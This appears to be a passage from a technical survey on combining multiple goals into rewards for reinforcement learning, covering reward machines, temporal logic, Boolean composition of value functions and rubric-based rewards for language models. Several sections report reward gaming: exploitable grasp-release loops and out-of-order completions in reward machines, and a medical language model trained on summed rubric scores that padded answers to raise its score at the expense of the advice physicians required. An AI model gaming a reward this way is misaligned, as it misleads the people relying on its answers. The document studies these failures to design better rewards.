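Let $m_t$ and $d_t$ be the scores for the mug and the drawer at step $t$, and let $T$ be the last step. Suppose that over ten steps, one arm alternates between kitchen states with scores $(m_t, d_t)$ of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), starting with the first, while another arm keeps both scores at 0.5. The table shows how to compute a single score for the whole episode under each reading.

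| Reading | Score for the episode | Alternating arm | Steady arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at every step | $\min_t \min(m_t, d_t)$ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both at the last step | $\min(m_T, d_T)$ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both at the same step, at some time | $\max_t \min(m_t, d_t)$ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Each at some time | $\min(\max_t m_t,\ \max_t d_t)$ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Drawer first, mug later | $\max_{i<j} \min(d_i, m_j)$ | 0.9 | 0.5 |

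The steady arm ranks higher under the first three readings, and the alternating arm ranks higher under the last two. The first reading is too strict for this task because the kitchen is unfinished when the arm starts. A less strict version gives a reward of $\min(m_t, d_t)$ at every step, which encourages the arm to finish early and then leave things as they are.

A learning algorithm needs a reward at each step, not just one score per episode. For "both at the last step", the agent gets $\min(m_T, d_T)$ at the end and nothing before. For the other readings, the system can update the episode's score at each step and give the agent the change as its reward. Under "each at some time", for example, it stores the best mug score and the best drawer score so far and rewards any increase in the smaller of the two. The alternating arm then receives 0.2 on the first step, 0.7 on the second and nothing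 afterwards, for a total of 0.9. The state must include both stored scores. Otherwise the same picture of the kitchen would give a reward of 0.7 on the second step and 0 on the fourth, and the reward would not be Markov.

"Each at some time" has more than one definition. In *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) define "one after the other" by splitting the episode into two parts, where the first part meets the first goal and the second part meets the second. They define "both" as one after the other in either order. Suppose an agent in a grid world has to reach something red and something triangular, and it steps once onto a red triangle. The agent has reached both, but it fails this definition because that one step can belong to only one part of the episode.

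### Adding up before or after combining

A designer can combine the goals' scores at each step and sum the results into the return, or sum each goal's scores first and then combine the totals. When the combination rule is the minimum, the two procedures rank the arms in opposite orders.

| Arm | Mug total | Drawer total | Minimum of the totals | Sum of the per-step minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
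| Steady | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The sum of the per-step minima can't exceed the smaller of the two totals, because the minimum at each step is no larger than either score. A high sum of minima therefore means that both totals are high, but both totals can be high even if the arm never meets both goals at once. A weighted sum gives the same result whether the scores are combined at each step or after totaling, so a designer has to choose between the two only when using a rule that limits how much a high score on one goal can make up for a low score on the other.

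Sometimes it is better to combine the goals' totals than to combine their scores at each step. For example, a robot arm that has to wipe a table and a counter with one cloth can't wipe both at the same moment. The per-step minimum of "is wiping the table" and "is wiping the counter" would always be 0, while the minimum of the totals would reward the arm for dividing its time.

### A reward machine, step by step

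Suppose the instruction is "close the drawer, then put the mug on the shelf". A reward machine, a formalism that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, represents this with yes-or-no propositions and a state diagram. The propositions are $C$, "the drawer is closed", and $S$, "the mug is on the shelf". A labelling function lists the propositions that hold at each step. The machine starts in $u_0$, moves to $u_1$ once $C$ holds, and then ends in $u_A$ once $S$ holds.

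| Current state | Proposition that triggers the move | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | $C$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | $S$ | $u_A$ | 1 |

If no listed proposition holds, the machine stays where it is and the reward is 0. An arm that follows the instruction produces this sequence:

| Step | Kitchen | Propositions that hold | Machine afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drawer open, mug on the table | None | $u_0$ | 0 |
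| 2 | Drawer closed, mug on the table | $C$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | Drawer closed, mug in the gripper | $C$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | Drawer closed, mug on the shelf | $C$, $S$ | $u_A$ | 1 |

But this machine also rewards an arm that does the jobs in the wrong order. If the mug reaches the shelf first, closing the drawer moves the machine to $u_1$. One step later the mug is still on the shelf, so the machine moves to $u_A$ and the arm gets a reward of 1. To enforce the order, the designer must add a move from $u_0$ to a failure state whenever $S$ holds there. The designer must also decide what happens if the drawer opens again before the mug reaches the shelf. If the drawer must stay closed, the machine needs a move from $u_1$ back to $u_0$.

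With the machine's state included, the reward is Markov again. If $s$ is the state of the kitchen, $u$ the state of the machine and $L$ the labelling function, the machine's next state and the reward are

$$u_{t+1} = \delta\bigl(u_t, L(s_{t+1})\bigr), \qquad r_{t+1} = \delta_r\bigl(u_t, L(s_{t+1})\bigr).$$

Both depend only on the current machine state and the new kitchen state. An agent that receives the pair $(s, u)$ can therefore learn with an ordinary algorithm. This assumes that $L$ makes no mistakes, since otherwise the machine can end up in a state that doesn't match what happened.

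### The same task as a formula

Temporal logic provides a compact notation for such tasks. In linear temporal logic, $G$ means "at every step", $F$ "at some step", $X$ "at the next step" and $U$ "until". Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Skill Machines*, use it to instruct a simulated robot to go to a button and then to a cylinder while never entering a blue region:

$$F(\text{button} \wedge X\,F\,\text{cylinder}) \wedge G\,\neg\text{blue}.$$

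In the kitchen, $F(C \wedge S)$ requires both goals at the same step, $F\,C \wedge F\,S$ requires each at some time, and $F(C \wedge X\,F\,S)$ requires a closed drawer and, at a later step, a mug on the shelf. Like the first version of the machine, the last formula allows the mug to be on the shelf from the start. The formula $(\neg S\ U\ C) \wedge F\,S$ rules this out by requiring the mug to stay off the shelf until the drawer is closed.

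Software can turn many of these formulas into state diagrams. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use a program called Spot for this, then attach a reward of 1 to the moves that complete the task.

In ordinary temporal logic, a goal is either true or false for an episode. A graded version uses scores between 0 and 1, replacing "and" with the minimum, "or" with the maximum and "not" with one minus the score. "At every step" is a long "and" over the steps, so it becomes a minimum over time, and "at some step" becomes a maximum over time. The episode scores in the first table are calculated this way. A graded score avoids a hard threshold but, like the minimum rule, gives a weak training signal, because a single score at a single step can determine the result.

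### Three ways to build the machine

Several systems train agents with reward machines that people don't have to code entirely by hand. ARM-FM, which Creus Castanver and colleagues compared with CLIP rewards, starts from a description of the task and a picture of the environment. The language model GPT-4o writes the reward machine, along with a Python function to detect each proposition and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model critiques the drafts, and a person can intervene. The agent receives an embedding of the current instruction, so it can reuse what it learned on tasks with similar instructions.

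*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a finished reward machine rather than a sentence. It trains a classifier to detect the machine's propositions, using recorded episodes in which every step is labelled. In *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), a language model writes the propositions and the reward machine, and a vision-language model detects the propositions in images. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, does both jobs.

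| System | Designer supplies | Detection of propositions |
|---|---|---|
| ARM-FM | Task description, picture and sometimes corrections | Generated code that reads the simulator's internal state |
| Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Reward machine and labelled episodes | Classifier trained on the labels |
| RM-VLM | Descriptions of the task and environment, recorded episodes and labels for a few of them | Gemma 4's labels, which then train a small classifier |

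A machine that rewards the agent only at the end leaves it without guidance for long stretches, and the three systems address this differently. ARM-FM rewards intermediate steps. In DoorKey, a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, its machine gives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. Dropping the key before the door opens subtracts 0.2, so the agent can't accumulate reward by picking it up again and again.

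Li and colleagues instead estimate how close the agent is to making each proposition true, and combine the estimates with the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". They use the result as a potential, as Goyal and colleagues do with their language bonus. The minimum always overestimates how close a conjunction is. Putting the mug on the shelf and putting it on the table may both be easy, but no arm can do both at once. With a true potential, such errors would not change which policy is best, but Li and colleagues left out the discount factor because training went better without it, which weakens that guarantee. RM-VLM also uses a potential, based on how far the machine has advanced, with an optional estimate of progress towards the next move.

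### What the agents learned

Creus Castanver and colleagues report their results as learning curves averaged over three runs. On three hard tasks in MiniGrid, agents with a reward machine earned nearly the full reward, while the same learning algorithm alone, that algorithm with a curiosity bonus, and a language model choosing the actions itself all made no progress. In Craftium, a three-dimensional world similar to Minecraft, agents with a reward machine learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, while agents rewarded only for the diamond made very little progress. On most of the robot-arm tasks, adding the machine's reward to the task's own reward produced higher success rates than the task's own reward alone.

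Agents with reward machines also learned all the tasks on which CLIP rewards had failed. Splitting the sentence may not be what helped, because ARM-FM's detectors also had better information. CLIP had only a picture, while ARM-FM's generated code checks whether a door is open by searching every cell of the simulator's grid, a record that doesn't exist for a real kitchen.

In Ground-Compose-Reinforce, the detectors work from the agent's observations. Li and colleagues tested it in GeoGrid, a grid world with coloured circles and triangles, and in DrawerWorld, a simulated robot with drawers and boxes. Agents completed the sequence "red triangle, green triangle, blue triangle" in every test episode. They succeeded in 94% of episodes on a task with six objects and rules about their order, and in 61% on a task that involved revealing and lifting a green box. Three comparison methods, which imitated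 recorded behaviour or predicted the reward for a whole task directly, succeeded in at most 5% of episodes on the sequence and never on the other two tasks. Agents also learned to pick up three boxes one after another, although no recorded episode involved handling more than one. In DrawerWorld, agents with the same machine and detectors but without the extra guidance from estimates of closeness earned nothing on any of the three tasks.

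Parac and Ardon provide the fairest comparison between a machine and a single question about the whole task, because both methods used the same vision-language model on the same images. One alternative had the model estimate the agent's progress on the full instruction, another had the model judge whether the agent had completed the instruction, and a third imitated the recorded behaviour. The table gives average success rates over five runs. The last column is for agents trained with correct labels instead of the model's.

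| Task | Best of the three alternatives | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: red, green, then blue triangle | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| GeoGrid: six objects, with rules about order | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| Robot: open the drawer and the window | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Robot: close both, then lock both | 10% | 53% | 97% |
| Robot: put a cube in the drawer | 6% | 87% | 86% |
| Robot: cube in the drawer and window open | 2% | 73% | 72% |
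| 3D room: red, green, then blue box | 21% | 74% | 75% |
| 3D room: three balls in order, never a box | 18% | 56% | 58% |

The gap is smallest for opening the drawer and the window, a task that only requires both to be open and whose result stays visible. In the 3D room, objects vanish when the agent picks them up, so a single image doesn't show which it picked up first. Correct labels barely raised success rates there, which means the bottleneck was learning to act.

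These success rates don't include translation errors, because Parac and Ardon trained the agents on machines written by experts and tested the language model's machines separately. The rates also need qualifying because Parac and Ardon used true success to choose the best checkpoint of each run, though they then measured success on new episodes.

In a further test that helps explain the advantage, Parac and Ardon had the model estimate progress along ideal episodes and measured how well its estimates followed the true order of the steps, where 1 is perfect agreement. For "reach a red object or a triangle", one question about the whole task scored 0.93 and separate questions scored 0.94. For "reach a triangle, then a circle", the single question scored 0.54, but splitting the episode when the agent reached the triangle raised this to 0.99. In this grid world, the gain came mainly from remembering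 that the first goal had been reached, and hardly at all from asking simpler questions.

### Errors in translating the sentence

Language models now translate short instructions into machines fairly reliably. Li and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, on four GeoGrid tasks, five times each. o3 was right every time. GPT-4o was right on three tasks but failed all five attempts at the fourth, which has six objects and needs a ten-state machine. Each of those five attempts had a single wrong move.

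In Parac and Ardon's test, Gemma 4 first wrote its own propositions and then produced a correct machine in 114 of 120 attempts. The other six were malformed, for instance because two moves applied at once. A program can catch such faults before training, but not a well-formed machine that describes the wrong task, as GPT-4o's did.

Gemma did worse when it had to combine independent goals in a single machine. If each goal must be met at some time, a single machine needs a state for every set of goals already met, so ten goals need 1,024 states. On three of the four robot tasks, all ten of Gemma's attempts at a single machine failed. When Gemma wrote a small machine for each goal and a program combined them, every attempt succeeded. These attempts used propositions that experts had supplied.

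People corrected ARM-FM's machines for some of the tasks. One machine had no transition for an agent that drops its key, and another gave rewards too rarely. For the robot tasks, a person rescaled the rewards because they led the robot to grasp an object and leave it where it was. Creus Castanver and colleagues show that intermediate rewards are safe if no loop through the machine has a positive total and the final reward outweighs everything before it. They state that all their machines avoid such loops, but the machine they list for the robot tasks contains one. Approaching the object adds 0.2 and grasping it adds 0.4, while letting go subtracts 0.4 and returns the machine to its first state. Each round of grasping and releasing gives a net reward of 0.2, so before discounting, eight rounds give more than the 1.5 for success.

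A correct translation also depends on choices that the instruction leaves open. Parac and Ardon use the word "then" in both the 3D room and GeoGrid, but they prompt the language model differently for each. For the 3D room, they instruct it to make any out-of-order pickup a failure. Their GeoGrid prompt has no such rule, so an agent can pass over a blue triangle on its way to the red one.

### Errors in detecting a proposition

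A wrong similarity score affects the reward at one step, but a wrong proposition can put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. Suppose a detector mistakes an open drawer for a closed one in 1% of frames. If these errors are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one error in an episode of 100 frames with the drawer open, and a single error is enough to move the kitchen's machine to $u_1$.

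Parac and Ardon measured this effect by flipping correct labels at random on the GeoGrid task with six objects. When they flipped 2% of the labels, the machine went wrong in 46% of episodes, and agents succeeded 55% of the time. At 5%, the machine went wrong in 75% of episodes and success fell to 16%.

RM-VLM reduces the damage from detector errors by keeping a probability for each machine state instead of choosing one state. At each step it updates these probabilities using the detector's known error rates and a description of what is physically possible. In GeoGrid, for example, every object has a colour and a shape. Suppose the task is to reach something red, and the detector finds 90% of true propositions and wrongly reports 5% of false ones. If it reports "red" but no shape on the first step, the probability that the agent has reached a red object is about 6%. If it reports "red" and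 "circle", the probability is 84%.

The agent's reward is the change in the expected total reward that the machine has given so far. If the machine gives a single reward of 1 at the end, the agent receives 0.6 when the probability of success rises from 0.1 to 0.7, and loses that 0.6 if later images reverse the rise. This method raised the success rate from 55% to 79% when 2% of the labels were flipped, and from 16% to 52% when 5% were flipped.

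The robot tasks were a harder test because Gemma's labels were poor. Its labels for whether the window was fully open were correct in 59% of frames, while always answering "no" would have been correct in 64%. But its labels for the locks were almost perfect, and a locked drawer or window cannot open. Including the locks in the machine let Parac and Ardon use reliable labels to check unreliable ones. On the task of opening the drawer and the window, agents succeeded 98% of the time with this method and 59% when the machine treated each label as correct.

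When the robot had to close the drawer and window and lock them, the method raised success from 16% to 53%, far below the 97% that agents reached with correct labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same reward, so detection errors weren't the only cause of that gap, but this algorithm did worse on the two tasks with the cube. The method also needs some labelled episodes to estimate how often the detector is wrong. In the test with 5% of labels flipped, assuming half the true error rate did no harm, but assuming twice the true rate reduced success from 52% to zero.

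## Combining learned values instead of rewards

In most of the methods so far, the designer decides how to combine the goals before training, so a new combination requires retraining. The alternative is to train the agent once on each basic goal and then combine what it has learned, without training on the combination. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) proved that this can produce optimal behaviour for any combination of the goals using "and", "or" and "not". The proof assumes conditions that similarity scores rarely meet.

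Zero-shot reinforcement learning is the ability to solve a new task without further training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the methods into two groups. Some learn a single value function that takes the reward as an input, and others learn something more basic and build each task's value function from it.

### What an ordinary value function leaves out

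An agent often learns a Q-function to choose actions. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards, so the best action is the one with the highest $Q$.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a red ball two steps to its left, a blue key three steps to its left and a red key six steps to its right. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, and the agent can walk past objects. Picking one up ends the episode, with a final reward of 2 if the object matches the goal and −0.1 otherwise. The agent has learned "pick up a red object" and "pick up a key" separately, and the designer now wants it to pick up the red key. A natural way to combine the two goals is to take the minimum of their Q-functions.

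| First step | $Q$ for "red" | $Q$ for "key" | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Right | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The agent goes left, away from the red key, and then walks back and forth between the ball and the blue key forever. Picking up either one would fail one of the tasks, but the minimum stays high near them because each task has a suitable object within reach.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues explain that an ordinary value function reflects only the nearest object that solves the task. Here the red key is never the nearest red object or the nearest key, so it doesn't affect any number in the table, and no formula applied to those numbers could find the key.

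### A value for every way the episode can end

The remedy is to learn a separate value for each possible end state $g$, such as holding the blue key, whether or not the current task rewards it. While the agent practises reaching $g$, it gets a modified reward:

$$\bar r(s,g,a) = \begin{cases} \bar r_{\text{MIN}} & \text{if } s \text{ is an end state other than } g,\\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

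Here $\bar r_{\text{MIN}}$ is a penalty so large that ending anywhere but $g$ is always the worst outcome. The goal-oriented value $\bar Q(s,g,a)$ is the best expected return under this reward. To act, the agent finds the end state and action with the highest value and takes that action.

*World Value Functions* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2022), by the same researchers, calls these world value functions. The agent builds its list of end states from experience and updates its estimates for all of them after each step. It therefore learns how to reach every end state it can, not just those that the training task rewards.

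In this algebra, "and" is the minimum, "or" is the maximum, and "not" is a reflection between the best and worst tasks:

$$\bar Q_{1\wedge 2} = \min(\bar Q_1, \bar Q_2), \qquad \bar Q_{1\vee 2} = \max(\bar Q_1, \bar Q_2), \qquad \bar Q_{\neg 1} = \bar Q_{\text{best}} + \bar Q_{\text{worst}} - \bar Q_1 .$$

In the best task every end state earns the higher final reward, and in the worst task every end state earns the lower one. The values for the corridor are below, with stepping left listed before stepping right.

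| Intended object | "Red" | "Key" | "Red and key" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 1.8, 1.6 | −0.3, −0.5 | −0.3, −0.5 |
| Blue key | −0.4, −0.6 | 1.7, 1.5 | −0.4, −0.6 |
| Red key | 1.2, 1.4 | 1.2, 1.4 | 1.2, 1.4 |

The highest value in the last column is 1.4, so the agent steps right and fetches the red key. For "a key that is not red", the reflection gives stepping left, toward the blue key, a "not red" value of 1.7 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.7. The "key" value of that step is also 1.7, so the agent goes left.

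Earlier researchers approximated "and" by averaging rewards, which lets a high reward for one goal make up for a low reward for another. In the corridor, the average for the red ball is 0.75, so the agent still chooses the red key when it is six steps away. If the key were 13 steps away, its value would be 0.7 and the agent would pick up the ball. With the minimum instead of the average, the agent would fetch the key even at that distance.

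If the designer asks for a blue ball, which this corridor doesn't contain, the agent picks up the red ball, because ending the episode quickly saves steps. The value is only −0.3, so a designer who checks it before letting the agent act can see that the request is impossible.

### The theorem and its conditions

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the minimum, maximum and reflection of optimal goal-oriented values are exactly the optimal values for the combined tasks. The theorem applies to tasks without discounting in which the agent has to reach an end state, under these conditions:

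- All tasks have the same states, actions and end states, and actions have the same effects in each.
- Actions have no random effects.
- The tasks' rewards differ only at the end states.

The main step of the proof is short. Let $G(s,g,a)$ be the total reward on the best route to $g$, not counting the final reward. The route and its cost are the same for every task, so $\bar Q_i(s,g,a) = G(s,g,a) + r_i(g)$, where $r_i(g)$ is task $i$'s final reward. Then

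$$\min\bigl(G + r_1(g),\; G + r_2(g)\bigr) = G + \min\bigl(r_1(g), r_2(g)\bigr),$$

which is the value of reaching $g$ when the final reward is the smaller of the two. The maximum and the reflection work the same way.

A fourth condition, that final rewards take only two values, makes the tasks a full Boolean algebra. All the usual laws of logic then hold. For example, no end state satisfies "red and not red".

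An agent that has learned two basic tasks can solve up to 16 combinations of them, and one that has learned $K$ can solve up to $2^{2^K}$. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent on two tasks in a four-room grid, reaching the top two rooms and reaching the left two rooms, and it could then solve all 16 combinations optimally. In a larger version with 40 end states, seven basic tasks were enough, while an earlier method that could only express "or" needed 40. Learning a goal-oriented value function took more experience than learning an ordinary one, but only by a constant factor.

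Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that two tasks, the best and the worst, are enough for any number of end states, so even seven is more than necessary. In any task, the values for an end state match those from the best task if that end state is a goal of the task, and those from the worst task otherwise. To combine "red" and "key", a program can therefore intersect the set of red objects with the set of keys, then copy the best task's values for objects in both sets and the worst task's values for the rest. The logic only selects end states, and the agent has already learned how to reach them.

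In grids with 4, 8 and 16 end states, this shortcut gave higher returns than combining basic tasks when the learned values were still inaccurate. With enough training, both methods became optimal. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suspect that errors build up when a formula applies one operation after another. Negation may add the most error, because it combines three estimates.

Randomness is a bigger problem. Suppose one move ends with the red ball 80% of the time, a second ends with the blue key 80% of the time, and both otherwise end with a useless grey box. A third move is equally likely to end with the ball or the key. If the goal is to get either object, the third move is best because it always succeeds. But it reaches each object only half the time, so the maximum of the goal-oriented values for the ball and the key favours one of the other moves. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that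 in the worst case every set of wanted end states needs a different action, so no small collection of learned values can cover them all.

The practical loss may be small. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues made the agent slip in random directions in the four-room grid, they still found policies that were optimal or very close to optimal. With 16 rooms, however, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found that returns fell further below the optimum as slips became more common.

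### From a sentence to a formula

A designer who writes goals in words still needs a way to translate "pick up the red key" into a formula such as "red and key". *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Compositional Policies* (Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2021) used T5-small, a language model with 60 million parameters, for this translation in BabyAI, a grid world with boxes, balls and keys. The agent first learned nine goal-oriented value functions, one for each of the six colours and three object types. The language model then learned by trial and error to translate 18 instructions, one for each combination of colour and type, into formulas. The agent ran each valid formula for 50 episodes, and the average result was the language model's reward.

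The agent learned the 18 tasks one after another in random order, moving to the next task when it succeeded in 95 of 100 episodes. The second task took 86% fewer training steps than the first, and the last took 98% fewer. Without the language model's pretraining on web text, the reductions were 6% and 80%. A single network trained on images and instructions learned the first several tasks, then reached the limit of 20,000 steps on the rest. This comparison favours the combined method, because the step counts leave out the training of its nine value functions.

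The language model received a reward of 1 for success and −2 for failure, because with a milder penalty it could end up producing a formula that used only colour or only type. Such a formula can still succeed often. Suppose the target is a red ball and there is one other object, equally likely to be any of the 18 kinds. That object is red but not a ball in 2 cases out of 18, so an agent that ignores type and chooses at random among the red objects succeeds in about 94% of episodes. It would pass the 95-in-100 test about half the time.

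The later system, CERLLA, also handles "or" and "not". *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2025) tests it on 162 BabyAI tasks, such as "pick up a red object that is not a ball". GPT-4 writes the formulas, but its prompt labels the nine value functions only with numbered symbols, so the system has to learn which one means "red". For each instruction, GPT-4 proposes ten formulas, and the agent tries each for 100 episodes. Formulas that succeed at least 92% of the time become examples in later prompts.

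| Agent | Training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CERLLA with GPT-4 | 19 million for the value functions, then about 600,000 | 92% |
| Same value functions with the correct formulas supplied | 19 million for the value functions | 92% |
| Single network trained on all the instructions | 21 million | About 80% |

The total amount of training is therefore similar, but further tasks need less because the value functions already exist. When Cohen and colleagues trained on a random half of the tasks and tested on the other half, CERLLA did about equally well on both, while the single network did noticeably worse on the test half. CERLLA with GPT-3.5 did no better than the single network on the full set, so the approach depends on a good translator.

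The 80% is also less impressive than it looks. Half of the tasks are negations of the other half, so a random object satisfies half of the tasks on average. Each episode has five objects, and at least one is guaranteed to be correct. If the other four are equally likely to be any kind, an agent that picks up an object at random succeeds about 60% of the time.

Both systems combine goals that describe a single object at the end of an episode. Instructions that specify an order require an additional method, such as the Skill Machines mentioned above, which run several combined skills in sequence.

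### Graded scores

In BabyAI, the simulator checks whether an object is red and returns yes or no, whereas a vision-language model gives a graded score. How much this difference matters depends on when the agent receives the score.

The theorem still holds if the agent receives the score only at the end state, because its proof doesn't require two-valued rewards. The minimum of the two learned values then gives the best behaviour for a task whose final reward is the smaller of the two scores. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also prove that an agent with one world value function can work out the values for a new task from its final rewards alone. A designer could therefore score each end state against a new sentence and get the values for that task without retraining the agent.

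But some laws of logic fail when scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An object that scores 0.5 for "red" also scores 0.5 for "not red", and so 0.5 for "red and not red", while a clearly red object scores close to 0. An agent given this contradictory instruction would look for something reddish-brown. Applying a threshold to each score restores these laws. The scale of the scores also matters, because the penalty for each step is subtracted from the final score. If raw cosines run from 0.20 to 0.30 and the penalty is 0.1 per step, one extra step cancels the difference between the right object and the wrong one.

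If the agent receives a similarity score at every step, as in most of the systems described earlier, the theorem no longer applies. The tasks now reward different things along the way, so the best route to an end state differs between them and $G$ is no longer the same for both. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, show what remains. If the combined reward is the minimum of the separate rewards at each step, then

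$$Q_{1\wedge 2}(s,a) \le \min\bigl(Q_1(s,a), Q_2(s,a)\bigr).$$

The minimum of the learned values is an upper limit on the value of pursuing all the goals together, and it can be far too high. Suppose the kitchen has a sloping shelf and a drawer that springs open, and the arm must choose one of two positions and stay there for ten steps. From the first position, it can hold the mug in place or push the drawer shut, but not both. From the second, it achieves each goal halfway.

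| Position | Value for the mug | Value for the drawer | Minimum of the values | True value of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that uses the minimum of the values chooses the first position and receives no reward. Each value is correct for an agent with only that goal, but the two values are based on different behaviour. Separate values for each end state wouldn't help, because the conflict arises before the episode ends.

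Adamczyk and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse such an agent can do than the best one. Unlike the simple upper limit, this one requires solving another learning problem for each combination, which loses much of the advantage of not training on the combination. Such limits can also correct an agent's estimates while it trains on the combination. This helped the agent learn faster in a 6 × 6 grid with two tasks joined by "or", where the maximum of the learned values is a lower limit.

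## Many written criteria in the training of language and image models

The agents described so far each had a handful of goals. A language model that answers medical questions may have to meet dozens of requirements in one answer, and the requirements change with each question. Since about 2025, many researchers have handled this with rubrics. A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to one question, and a second language model, the judge, checks each answer against the list. The training system then has to combine the judge's verdicts into one number, the reward.

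### From a rubric to a reward

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how to combine such verdicts, describes the usual recipe. For criterion $i$, the judge returns a verdict $s_i$, which is 1 if the criterion applies to the answer and 0 if not. Each criterion has a weight $w_i$, which is negative for things the answer should avoid. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i},$$

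with values below 0 or above 1 cut off. Gunjal and colleagues, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call this explicit aggregation. Viswanathan and colleagues also trained language models on checklists, in work from 2025.

Like the generative judges described earlier, a rubric's judge avoids the limits of single embeddings, and its yes-or-no verdicts are all on the same scale. A designer can also see which criteria an answer failed. Judges are slow, but a language model's episode is a single answer, so one call per answer is enough.

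The criteria still differ in how hard they are to meet, and this matters when the reward is a sum. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the rubric has six criteria of equal weight. Three concern urgency and require the response to ask the baby's age, name the warning signs, and say when the baby needs to see a doctor immediately. The other three concern home care and cover fluids, light clothing and the right dose of medicine.

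| Answer | Urgency | Home care | Sum | All-or-nothing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers urgency fully, nothing else | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Touches on both, but never says when to see a doctor | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Covers home care fully, nothing else | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column counts a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$, and $\tilde w_k$ is the total weight of group $k$ (ignoring signs), the reward is

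$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}.$$

The second answer ranks first under the sum but last under the grouped formula. The first and third answers tie under both rules because the grouped formula still adds up the groups, so full marks for home care can make up for saying nothing about urgency.

Grouping also changes how much each criterion can add to the expected reward during training. Under the sum, raising the probability of meeting any one criterion from 0 to 1 always adds 0.17. Under grouping, as with any product, the gain depends on how often the model meets the other criteria in the group. If it meets each of the other two urgency criteria independently with probability 0.5, going from never to always saying when to see a doctor adds 0.13. If that probability is 0.9, the same change adds 0.41.

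A third option is to have the judge read the whole list and give one overall score, for instance from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. As with a composite prompt, the designer can't tell how much each criterion counts.

### The same criteria with a different rule

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on medical questions with each kind of reward. It then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, the same kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The table gives averages over three training runs.

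| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
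| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model wrote about four times as much as before. When told "My baby has a fever", it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long text.

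The researchers could see this incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. With the summed reward, naming an item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. A model could therefore drop the key advice, mention one more item and still increase its reward. With the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3 points.

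In ProRubric, the study's own method, a language model sorts each question's criteria before training into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. It rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a condition that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric reduced the loss of appropriateness from 28.1 points to 17.3, but the trained model still did far worse on this measure than the untrained one.

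ProRubric changes both the wording of the criteria and the rule for combining them. The rewards with all-or-nothing groups and with one overall mark keep every criterion word for word, and they recovered 8.9 and 10.7 points respectively, so the choice of rule matters even when the wording stays the same. However, strict conjunction did no better than one overall mark or partial credit. In all of these rewards, the judge no longer scores each criterion alone for the system to add up.

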